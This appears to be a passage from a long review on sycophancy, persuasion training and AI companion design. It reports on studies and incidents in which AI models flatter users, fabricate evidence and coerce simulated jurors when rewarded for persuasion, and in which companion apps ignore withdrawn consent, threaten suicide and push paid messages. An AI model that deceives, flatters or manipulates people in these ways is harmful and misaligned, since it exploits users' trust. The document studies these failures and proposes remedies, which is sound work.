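The new model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the evaluation and A/B results. It relied on the results and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

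The episode is evidence from a real product, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The sycophancy was also widespread rather than confined to a vulnerable few, which may be why people noticed it so quickly. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, called any use of thumbs-up data risky in a comment reproduced in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. That is reasonable advice about training a model to maximise the ratings, but it seems too strong if it means never looking at them, since a thumbs-down often reveals a real fault.

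### Why people reward flattery

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel with a friend usually tells only one side of it. If the chatbot agrees with her, she feels better at once. If she then refuses to apologise, some of the harm falls on the friend, who doesn't get to rate the reply.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined this with people's own conflicts. Participants picked a situation similar to one they had been in and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. In the non-sycophantic version, the model politely said the participant had been in the wrong. The study concluded that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI.

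The comparison model was told to find the participant at fault, so a difference between the two groups could come from its criticism as well as from the other model's flattery. A designer would also want to know how people respond to an adviser that asks what the friend would say and hasn't decided in advance who is to blame. Still, real conflicts are a better test than quiz questions, because the participants had something to lose by admitting they were wrong.

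If flattery also makes people rely more on an AI companion, a company that trains the companion on user ratings and return visits will reinforce flattery through both. Any damage to a user's friendships will affect her satisfaction with the companion only much later, if at all.

### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

Market competition can produce the same kind of reward without a thumbs-up button. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personas said which they preferred and why. One training method used only the winning messages. Another, called text feedback, also taught the model to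 predict the audience's comments.

El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models compete for the same audience, and used GPT-4o to look for false claims. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Contests won by the trained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
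| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

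The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand, and it might disappear with a different sample of products. Qwen's false claims on social media nearly tripled, which is much less likely to be due to chance. Llama won more readers there while making fewer false claims, so winning an audience doesn't always require more lying.

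El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). So what a model learns from simulated shoppers can work on real ones. Most of the trained model's descriptions contained no detected false claim, so this result doesn't show that people preferred the false ones.

Checking for false claims also misses manipulation that works by leaving facts out. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for shifting a simulated receiver's opinion. They point out that revealing selected facts can persuade better than revealing everything. An AI companion that warns a user about losing her chat history, but doesn't mention that she can download it, would pass a check for false statements.

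### Does a relationship score protect the other person?

A possible solution is to also reward the model for staying on good terms with the person. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to pursue a private goal in conversations of about 10 to 20 turns without damaging the relationship.

Under their method, a second model scores each turn on six dimensions: progress towards the goal, choice of tactics, sensitivity to the other person's feelings, staying in character, coherence, and general quality as a conversational turn. For each dimension it writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria suited to the moment, and the score is the share that the turn passes. The weights change as the conversation goes on. Rapport counts for more at the start, the goal in the middle, and a good ending near the close. The reward for turn $t$ is

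$$\tilde{R}_t = 0.3\,R_{\text{process},t}, \quad\text{plus } R_{\text{outcome}} \text{ on the last turn},$$

where $R_{\text{process},t}$ is the weighted average of the six scores and $R_{\text{outcome}}$ measures final success. The training method estimates how much future reward each point in a conversation is likely to lead to, so the model can learn that a friendly remark early on helps it get its way later.

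After training, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights reached its goal in 52.3% of conversations on one set of test scenarios, up from 42.3%. Its relationship score rose from 0.31 to 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a separate comparison, removing the score for sensitivity cut the relationship score from 0.52 to 0.40 and barely affected success. So rewarding sensitivity does make a model more considerate in manner.

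But the relationship score measures only how much more or less the other person likes the model by the end. The judge is instructed to ignore whether that person achieved their own goal, and honesty is not one of the six dimensions. Human raters agreed closely with the automatic relationship scores, which confirms only that the judge measures liking accurately.

In the cancellation example, if the companion begs and nags, the user may become irritated and the relationship score will fall, so the score offers some protection against open pressure. It doesn't protect her from the false deadline, because she renews, thanks the companion for telling her about the discount, and likes it more. Confirming the cancellation may also earn a good relationship score, but it fails the goal. Training a model this way would therefore create an incentive for pleasant lies.

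In one of the paper's examples, a character called Ethan has to speed up Benjamin's slow play in a board game without offending him. When the untrained model played Ethan, Benjamin set himself a one-minute limit, and the judge gave Ethan zero for the goal because he hadn't proposed the solution. When the trained model played Ethan, he suggested a timer, Benjamin agreed to ninety seconds, and the judge gave full marks. The scores follow the rules, since Ethan's task was to propose something, and his suggestion was fair. But the example shows another difficulty, because a companion trained on such scores would get no reward when a user solved a problem by herself.

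A score that protected the other person would have to include her own goals and whether the model told her the truth. It would also have to include her opinion after she learned the model's goal, which a judge can't find in a transcript that ends before she learns it.

### Comparing the goals a company might choose

A system can raise every measure in this table without serving the user.

| Goal | What it captures | How a system can game it |
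|---|---|---|
| Session length | Enjoyment and interest | Stalling, stirring up worries, making it awkward to say goodbye |
| Ratings | How a reply felt at the time | Flattery, hidden errors, promises that fail later |
| Renewals | Whether the service seems worth paying for | False deadlines, guilt, dependence, making it costly to leave |
| Later endorsement | Whether she is glad, on reflection | Hiding what happened, reshaping her standards, losing unhappy users |
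| Measured wellbeing | How her life is going | Influencing her answers, short-term comfort, benevolent lies |

Session length is the worst of these for a companion. It gives a good answer that lets someone go to bed a lower score than a conversation that keeps them up all night worrying. It also rewards the messages some companion apps send to try to keep people from leaving when they say goodbye.

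Ratings are better because they record the user's opinion, but users give them too early. Renewals come a few weeks later, so they can reveal that a product stopped being useful once its initial charm wore off. But the companion can also make a user dependent on it in those weeks, and renewal data look the same whether users are dependent or loyal.

Later endorsement means asking a user some time afterwards whether she is glad the system acted as it did, knowing what it did and why. This is the best of the five at catching lies, provided that someone tells her about them first. If she still believes the false claim that a discount was ending, she may be grateful for the reminder.

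Measured approval also depends on who is surveyed. Suppose 100 people use an AI companion, 40 leave feeling cheated, and 54 of the remaining 60 say they are glad they used it. A survey of current subscribers would show 90% approval, though only 54% of all users approved. A system rewarded for the survey result could improve it by driving critics away. The sample has to include former users, and people outside the chat should ask the questions so that the companion can't coach anyone.

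A user's approval, like her consent, is weaker evidence if an AI companion has spent months shaping what she wants. The company can ask her in advance what she would count as a bad outcome and compare her later answer with that one, although she is also entitled to change her mind.

Measured wellbeing seems like the kindest goal, and it would count loneliness or lost sleep against the companion. But to measure the companion's effect, a company would have to compare users with similar people who didn't have it, since someone who separated from a partner a few months ago may be recovering anyway. The companion could also raise a user's scores for a while by helping her avoid everything that frightens her. And if lying could make her happier, this goal would reward the lie, so the companion would still need a rule of honesty.

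The experiments above tested ratings and audience choices. The case against training on the other goals rests mainly on the incentive argument, and no one knows how quickly a real system would learn to game a wellbeing survey. The slower goals are also harder to train on, because one answer after three months gives an algorithm very little information about which of several thousand messages helped.

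Later endorsement and wellbeing are therefore more useful for judging a whole product than for rewarding single replies. The company in the cancellation example should remove renewals from the reward, along with any other measure of whether users do what the company wants. It can still count renewals for its accounts, and it can withdraw a version of the companion that former users regret or that leaves people lonelier. But it should limit how many versions it tries. If it keeps testing new versions until one passes the survey, it is optimising for the survey, and the version that passes may simply be the best at getting good answers.

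## Training a model to influence people honestly

The operator of a companion app can stop rewarding its model for subscription renewals, because selling subscriptions isn't the companion's job. A charity with a fundraising agent, or a clinic whose chatbot urges smokers to quit, can't simply stop rewarding persuasion, because the model's job is to change people's minds. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether training can make a model do this honestly. The researchers rewarded small language models for changing a simulated listener's mind, recorded how often the models lied to or pressured the listener, and tried several ways to stop it.

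### A prosecutor rewarded for changing a juror's mind

The researchers built a game from records of criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and sees a list of the evidence. Another plays a juror, who knows what the case is about but learns the evidence only from the prosecutor. The prosecutor gets three turns, and after each one the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. A checker can compare each claim with the list to see whether the prosecutor made it up, which is hard to do in an open debate.

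The prosecutor's reward is

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial belief in guilt, $\mu_3$ is the belief after the third turn, and $r_f$ is a score for using the required format. A sceptical juror starts at 0.1 and a neutral one at 0.5. If a sceptical juror ends at 0.8, the prosecutor earns 0.7 plus the format bonus. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but the reward was the same whether it was honest or not.

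The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 and 8 billion weights. The researchers trained them on 1,121 cases by reinforcement learning and kept another 100 for testing.

Another model checked the transcripts for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which Wei and colleagues class as misaligned. Four distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. Wei and colleagues call the other seven coercive: threats, social punishment, creating dependency, discouragement, impersonating an authority, misstating the rules of the decision, and "belief coercion". Belief coercion means telling the juror what to conclude, for example that the evidence now puts guilt above 90%, so "coercive" here includes pressure much milder than a threat of violence.

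After 100 training steps, the average effect on a sceptical juror had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a maximum of 0.9. The number of different misaligned strategies per game grew by more than a quarter, and invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub, although the case came from court records that end in 1913.

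A model trained against neutral jurors used false information in 73% of games, and one trained against sceptical jurors did so in nearly all games. A likely reason is that the real evidence is often not enough to convince a sceptic. If the same holds for sales, models would lie most to the customers with the best reasons to refuse.

After the courtroom training, the models also lied more in roles they had not been trained for. They made up substantially more when playing a house seller or a nutritionist, and the larger model's fabrications more than doubled. An operator that trains a model to sell and later gives it a companion persona should therefore test it again for lying.

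Lying works unusually well in this game because the juror is told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true. Most shoppers are less trusting, though someone who has confided in an AI companion for months may be as trusting as the juror.

Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 transcripts to see which strategies were associated with a stronger final belief in guilt, after adjusting for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest associations, but logical appeals were also linked to stronger belief. These correlations don't prove that any one tactic changed a juror's mind. They suggest that the models had honest ways to earn reward, but that the reward did not favor honest tactics over dishonest ones.

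### Lying or mistaken?

A prosecutor model might invent a witness because it has learned that invented witnesses work, or because it has lost track of what is on the list. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination. Their use of "deception" is narrower than usual. The juror forms the same false belief either way, but the difference could matter for choosing a remedy, since better fact-checking might help a model that can't recognise its own inventions more than a penalty would.

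To separate the two, the researchers collected invented claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, 100 from each stage. They then asked the models whether each claim about the case was true. In one version, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, the researchers replayed the conversation up to just before the invented claim, and a judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer.

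The inventions from late in training were easier to recognise as false, but the models themselves got worse at recognising them. Given the same claims, a model from late in training accepted more of them as true than an earlier version did. Models also made more mistakes during the trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is not deliberate. That seems right, although a model's answer to a direct question is only indirect evidence of what produced the original claim.

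### Four remedies

*Guidance* changes only the prompt, adding definitions of all 42 strategies and marking the 11 misaligned ones as forbidden. This helped a little at first, but the effect faded once training rewarded belief change. In one case the model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then gave a letter a date that appeared nowhere in the evidence.

*Clean demonstrations* change the model's weights before reinforcement learning begins. A teacher model played 200 of the training cases, the checker removed every transcript with a misaligned strategy, and the prosecutor trained on the remaining 614 transcripts. The teacher was either the prosecutor's own original model or GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. When rewarded only for belief change, the prosecutors quickly went back to misaligned tactics, although those taught by GPT-5.4-mini used them somewhat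 less than the rest.

A *penalty* changes the reward itself:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\,n,$$

where $n$ is the number of different misaligned strategies that the checker finds in the game.

*Training to spot fabrication* adds a second task. The model learns to label claims about a case as true or false, while still earning its main reward for changing the juror's mind. Invented claims tend to be short, so some of the false claims are real evidence with one detail altered, which prevents the model from relying on length alone.

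The table gives the main results on the sceptical juror, with the smaller model's figure first.

| Remedy | When measured | Misaligned strategies per game | Effect on the juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before RL | Down 6% and 14% | Not the aim at this stage |
| Guidance, own demonstrations | Before RL | Down 19% and 27% | Not the aim at this stage |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | Before RL | Down 45% and 16% | Not the aim at this stage |
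| Guidance, penalty | After 200 RL steps | Down 57% and 55% | Up 27% and 26% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations, penalty | After 200 RL steps | Down 72% and 61% | Up 31% and 49% |
| Training to spot fabrication | After 100 RL steps | Almost the same as with no remedy | Still rewarded in full |

Models trained to spot fabrication became almost flawless at labelling false claims but kept making them. Models trained with the penalty used fewer misaligned tactics but got no better at recognising fabrications. So a company can't assume that a model will be honest with customers because it scores well on a fact-checking test.

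The penalty made the biggest difference, but it made the models less persuasive. Without it, and with an ordinary prompt, training raised the smaller model's effect on the juror by about 75% and more than doubled the larger one's. The combination did best because a model that has seen good honest arguments starts out with something to use in place of lies, and the penalty stops later training from undoing what it learned. With the penalty alone, the models seem to have found few effective honest arguments. The combined method brought these small models to roughly the same balance of persuasiveness and honesty as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

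The penalty could probably be better. Suppose an invented witness would move the juror's belief from 0.5 to 0.9. The lie adds 0.4 to the model's reward and the penalty subtracts 0.3, so the model still gains by lying. Because the formula counts each strategy once, a second invented witness adds no further penalty. An operator could penalize every false claim, and make each penalty larger than the maximum reward the juror's belief could provide. But the checker will sometimes mistake an honest argument for a dishonest one, and a model that faces a very heavy penalty may learn to say as little as possible.

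Penalties also reduced pressure more than they reduced distortion. A reader can easily spot an order to convict in a transcript, but will notice a slightly altered fact only by comparing it with the evidence. This fits the earlier argument that training favours whatever tactics the judge is worst at catching.

The measured size of the improvement relies heavily on one model's judgment. The same Qwen model played the juror, decided the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards. If it fails to recognise some misaligned strategies, the prosecutor could have learned to use them, and the final count would miss them too. The researchers had people review Qwen's judgments of misalignment in 30 transcripts, including some from models trained with the penalty, and the reviewers agreed 95% of the time. That is reassuring, but they saw Qwen's judgments first, which tends to raise agreement.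 The reviewers were also computer science students specialising in language, and no real jurors or customers took part.

### What the best model still does

Wei and colleagues print part of a transcript in which a model trained with the combined method argues the stolen bag case again. The prosecutor no longer mentions the pub video and relies on real evidence, such as the clothes a constable found under a bed and the defendants' denial that there was another room. The juror's belief rises from 0.1 to 0.35 and then to 0.82.

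But in those two rounds the prosecutor never mentions that one defendant's wife testified that she carried the bag into the front room herself. Leaving things out is not one of the 11 forbidden strategies, and the prosecutor's role in the game includes choosing which evidence to reveal. This is tolerable in a real trial because a defence lawyer can bring up the rest. A user alone with her AI companion has no one to do that, so this penalty would not catch a one-sided warning about her chat history.

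The list of 31 permitted strategies is also permissive. It includes appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, doing someone a favour in the hope of getting one back, and presenting information that confirms what a person already believes. In the cancellation example, the deadline would count as misaligned because it is false, but the plea might pass as an ordinary emotional appeal unless the checker noticed that the companion's loneliness was invented. An operator that borrows this method should therefore write its own list of prohibited strategies and include misleading omissions and appeals to unwarranted guilt.

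In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade a simulated listener. After every turn, they asked the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the model understood her worries, whether it was persuasive, and whether she felt more open to the proposal. They rewarded the model whenever her answers moved towards yes. The model won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version without these questions.

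All three questions favour the persuader, and Liu and colleagues note that they never asked whether listeners felt pressured. Their listeners become more stubborn when someone pushes them, so the reward, like the relationship score in *SocialRL*, discourages clumsy pressure but not pleasant lies. Their method would allow a question such as "Do I feel pressured?", scored in reverse, and a designer who uses the method should add one.

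### Written rules

The large developers write detailed documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both rule out manipulating users. The version of the constitution published in January 2026 accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. That test is sensible for AI companions too, since a user might be happy to rely on one for a morning reminder but dismayed to find that she no longer phones her sister.

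A developer can put a rule in a model's prompt, use it to write or select examples for the model to imitate, or give it to another model that scores replies during reinforcement learning. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, combines the last two methods. A model uses written principles to criticise and rewrite its own replies, and a model then uses such principles to choose between replies.

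Wei and colleagues tried the same set of definitions in the prompt, in the demonstrations and in the reward. When the rules were in the prompt, or even in the demonstrations, the model stopped following them once the reward favoured breaking them. It followed them much more reliably when the reward penalised breaking them.

An operator that builds on someone else's model may assume that the developer has already dealt with manipulation. But if the operator then trains the model further on sales or ratings, it may weaken what the developer taught, much as Williams and colleagues did to a model whose safety training had made it behave well. Whoever does the last round of training has to include the rules against manipulation in that round's reward.

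### When the system can change the judge

Penalizing bad tactics requires a list of them, and a system may find one that isn't on the list. Several researchers have tried to state the problem more generally, in terms of the system's effect on the person. The difficulty is that the system's success is judged by the standards of a person whom the system can change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. As he is now, he would hate this, and the first time counts as −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he values each further dose at +100. If the system maximises his satisfaction at each moment, then over three steps it gets

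$$-100 + 100 + 100 = 100,$$

and over ten steps 800. With three steps or more, its best plan is to convert him.

A system that serves Bob's original wishes protects him if he starts out sensible. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later has doubts, it would have to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious flaw in each. The table describes them in terms of a companion's user.

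| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Any change that wins her approval pays |
| Hers at the start | The system holds her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Hers as it would have developed without the system | The system won't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| Hers at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
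| Hers now, ignoring all later effects | Tricks that work at once still pay |
| One version of her that the designer picks | The designer has to know which version is right |
| Every version of her, compared with having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Training on human ratings comes closest to the second row, because people rate a reply after it has had its effect on them.

The method in the sixth row, scoring each reply only by its immediate result, is easy to build, but it removes the incentive only for manipulation that takes time to work. A companion trained this way gains nothing in April from having discouraged a user from seeing her friends in March, but training still rewards the plea and the false deadline, which work the same night. A short horizon can even encourage behaviour whose harm comes later, such as clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the reader's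 trust over time. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly for that reason.

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and the most attractive in principle. It lets the system change someone only if every version of her, before and after, would prefer the result to having no system. Teaching a willing student algebra might pass, but starting a romance with a lonely person might not, since one of the people she could become may regret it. Carroll and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even with no theory of which wishes count. But none of the formulas in the table determines which changes are acceptable, so a designer who wants a companion to do anything interesting will have to judge that herself.

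### Taking the profit out of changing someone

Two earlier methods are meant to remove the incentive without defining what a good change would be. Both were designed for recommender systems, the programs that choose what a social media user sees next.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, make the system please more than one version of the user. In simplified notation, it maximises the total over time of

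$$r(x_t, u_t) + \nu_1\, r(x_t, u_0) + \nu_2\, r(x_t, u_t^{\text{rnd}}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks, and $r$ is how much she would value it. The first term uses her current preferences, the second her preferences at the start, and the third the preferences she would have developed if the system had shown her items at random. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the second and third terms count.

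Suppose a news app can either keep giving a reader local news or get her hooked on outrage. She would value local news at 0.6 whether asked at the start, after being left alone, or once hooked. She would value outrage at 0.1 at the start, 0.2 if left alone, and 0.9 once hooked. Judged only by her preferences once hooked, outrage scores higher. If her other two valuations are added with a weight of 1 each, local news scores higher, by 1.8 to 1.2. If they are added with a weight of 0.3 each, outrage scores higher, by 0.99 to 0.96. The choice of weights can therefore determine which option the app prefers.

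In their simulation, an ordinary reinforcement-learning recommender drove users' tastes towards a single point, while the penalised one kept them much closer to where they would otherwise have gone. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. In a more realistic test, where the system had to learn from past records how tastes change, it reduced engagement by about 14%. Neither figure predicts how much engagement a real company would lose, because the researchers designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would increase engagement.

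In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world, such as a person's political views, *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by interfering with it. Their method scores an action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some harmless default action, so the system gets no credit for results it achieves by changing that part.

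They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a man is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, training evaluates the plan as if the man were still on the path, where the short path leads nowhere, so the agent goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the agent will use the short path, because it is free to respond to changes that it has no incentive to cause. (The example is silent on whether it should fish him out.)

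In the cancellation example, the default would be the plain confirmation, after which 5% of users renew. The plea raises that to 40% by making users feel guilty. If training scores the plea as if the user felt only as guilty as she would after the confirmation, the renewal rate used for scoring drops to about 5%, and the plea has no advantage over the confirmation.

The honest warning also works by changing her mind, however, because it tells her something true that she hadn't thought of. If the operator counts all her beliefs as delicate, the companion gets no reward for informing her. If the operator exempts true beliefs, it needs a judge of truth, which brings back all the problems with such judges. A path-specific objective therefore suits a companion that shouldn't be persuading anyone better than it suits a fundraiser.

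Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that removing the incentive isn't enough. Their simulated readers grew fonder of whatever topic they saw, so their tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random. The method slowed the drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Similarly, an AI companion with no incentive to make a user dependent might still do so by being pleasant company every night.

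All these methods need an assumption about what the person would have been like without the system's influence. The 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues uses random recommendations as a stand-in. Farquhar and colleagues allow a trusted default policy, a rule for how preferences usually develop, or the assumption that preferences stay the same. The 2024 analysis assumes that the system has an option equivalent to doing nothing. These baselines are at least understandable for a recommender, but it is much less clear what random behaviour would mean for a companion chatbot, and silence is hardly neutral towards someone who has talked to it every evening since her separation.

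Comparing users with similar people who don't have the companion would show only how it changes people on average, but the formulas require a prediction of who each user would have become without it. None of these papers tested its method on a deployed chatbot. The two from 2022 used simulations, and the one from 2024 worked through small invented examples. For a company building a persuasive chatbot now, penalizing particular tactics is more practical, because a checker needs only the transcript and a list of the facts to apply the penalties.

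## Designing how a companion starts, deepens and ends contact

An operator that penalizes particular tactics needs to target different ones as a user's relationship with a companion goes on. Early on, the companion may declare a love that the user hadn't asked for, or coax out secrets that help it time a sales offer. A false deadline comes months later, at the end of the relationship.

### Starting and escalating

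Many people who end up with an AI partner weren't looking for one. For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), Ma, He and colleagues interviewed 17 adults who had been romantically involved with an AI. Sixteen had started out of curiosity, and one had set out to date a chatbot. One woman asked for workout advice, drifted into talking about her unhappy marriage, and eventually ordered engraved rings and held a wedding with the AI. Another had only wanted help with a legal case. Romance is common on apps that offer it, though. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) mentions an earlier study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, which found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

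Sometimes the companion makes the first romantic advance. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young people from seven countries about romances with AI that began when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also reviewed their chat histories and shared excerpts. The products included Replika, Character.ai, ChatGPT and Claude.

One woman's romance with an AI began when it wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing and thanked "my human partner" at the end. She asked what that meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. One man had set up a scene in which he and his companion slept in separate rooms, but the companion wrote itself into his bed. Neither person seems to have minded.

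One woman complained that her companion turned every subject into a sexual one. When she objected, it told her that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature. Another woman was acting out a dinner with her companion when it started to describe her as delicious. She told it to stop, and it apologised but then started again. Both women had withdrawn any consent they had given earlier, but the software carried on.

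Some companions also created conflict. One, playing a professor, kept accusing a woman of being interested in the male student sitting next to her. Another angrily blocked its user whenever they quarrelled, and she had to win it back. The app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day, and she used them up much faster during a quarrel and then had to pay for more. In the worst case, a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel told a woman to change her dress before a party, and threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up with it. Afterwards she said she was scared to try an AI relationship again.

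Chen and Hiniker call such features *relationship-based deceptive patterns* because they exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. The interviews are good evidence that these things happen, but not of how often, because there were only 16 participants and some had already posted publicly about their relationships. The interviews also can't show that anyone designed the behaviour. The model behind the jealous professor may have learned it from melodramatic novels, and the quarrels may have led to a paywall only because the app counts messages. An operator could find out by checking whether the versions it tuned for engagement produce more quarrels. Whether or not the behaviour was designed, the operator shouldn't charge users for messages they send to appease the companion.

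### Letting the user set the pace

The most detailed proposal for controlling escalation comes from a study of "With-you", an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social and dating app Soul. For *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 16 of its users, 15 of them women, and analysed 56 posts from the character's profile. The first author also kept a diary of her conversations with the character for about three months.

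Soul's character used pet names and declared affection within the first few exchanges, which many users found forced. They expected closeness to grow slowly and described an instant declaration as unearned. Telling the character to slow down didn't help much. When one woman tried, it replied that it was her husband and asked why it shouldn't express intimacy. Soul also displays a bar that fills as the relationship deepens, with a button that lets users pay to fill it faster.

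Lai and Cheon recommend settings that the user can change at any time. She would choose how the companion addresses her, which topics are off limits (such as a shared future, for now), how often it may message her first, and whether it may use voice. With a single action, she could return it to a neutral tone, stop its unprompted messages or suspend the romance.

A setting is useful only if the software follows it. The operator should store the user's choices outside the conversation, check each reply against them before she sees it, and give the notification scheduler access to them. Typing "slow down" in the chat should change the stored setting. Otherwise, the model will return to its default behavior a few messages later.

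The rules for increasing intimacy should also differ from the rules for reducing it. Suppose the app has four levels: friendly, affectionate, romantic and sexual. The companion should move up a level only when the user clearly chooses to, and it shouldn't keep asking them to. The user should be able to move down with one sentence, and the companion should comply without asking questions or becoming less kind. Chen and Hiniker suggest that a companion match the intimacy of the user's own messages. This is a good rule within a level, but it is risky as the only rule, because a companion that answers each message slightly more warmly than the user wrote it can greatly increase the intimacy over a few months without ever making a noticeable advance.

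The companion also shouldn't interpret a user's refusal. When Lai refused a virtual kiss, the character backed off, but instead of just saying "Of course," it told her it understood that she was conservative about physical contact. This comforted her for a moment, but she disliked having a machine assess her personality.

Nobody has built or tested these controls. They would take away some of the pleasure of romance by making it less spontaneous, and the woman who liked the dedication in her essay would have missed that surprise. An app could let people who want surprises switch them on within whatever level they have chosen. Lai and Cheon raise the harder problem that a well-paced romance is more convincing and may therefore make users more dependent. Pacing controls can block unwanted advances, but they don't keep a user from becoming too attached to a companion whose advances she welcomes.

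### What the companion learns and keeps

Ma and colleagues found that people in love with AI partners became less guarded about their privacy as intimacy grew, and that the AI partners sometimes encouraged them to disclose personal details. The companions in Chen and Hiniker's study ended nearly every turn with another question. When one man said he had been feeling low, talked about it, and reported feeling better, his companion continued the conversation by asking him to describe exactly what kind of better he felt.

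Users also value being remembered. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants took it as proof of real care when her companion brought up a small detail she had mentioned days before. The Soul boyfriend, however, called one woman by a stranger's name, and others had to keep telling it who they were. Some users laughed this off, but others felt that they didn't matter to it. Storing less about users would therefore make companions worse at something they value.

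A better approach is to show users what the system remembers. Lai and Cheon suggest a panel where users can read, correct and delete each stored fact, choose topics that the companion may never store, and decide whether it remembers a conversation after that night. When the companion has forgotten something, it should say so instead of inventing a memory. Six of the 14 platforms that Ma and colleagues examined in mid-2025 already let users edit the companion's memory.

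Being able to edit a stored fact doesn't stop the operator from using it for another purpose. When a woman on Soul confided something painful to her AI boyfriend, it suggested that she buy a virtual teddy-bear ice cream. Lai and Cheon want operators to keep sales prompts out of sensitive conversations and move them to neutral places such as the home screen. But a home-screen offer can also exploit a confidence if the program that times it has access to what she said. So the operator should also separate its systems by purpose, so that the companion can use what the user tells it in conversation, but the programs that set prices, choose discounts, predict cancellations and place advertisements never receive it.

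In the cancellation example, limits on reuse would prevent the company from sending a discount to every user who has recently mentioned a separation. They wouldn't stop the companion from pleading more tenderly with her, because the model that writes the plea also has access to what she said about the separation. Only changing what training rewards can protect her from that. Her messages are also hard to remove from a model once it has been trained on them, so the operator shouldn't train on intimate conversations unless she has specifically agreed to it.

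### Warmth and dependence

*Emotional dependence* means relying on a system for comfort so much that it harms the person or crowds out other relationships. Researchers can use interviews to describe it, but to learn whether a warmer companion causes it, they have to assign people at random to different systems and follow them over time.

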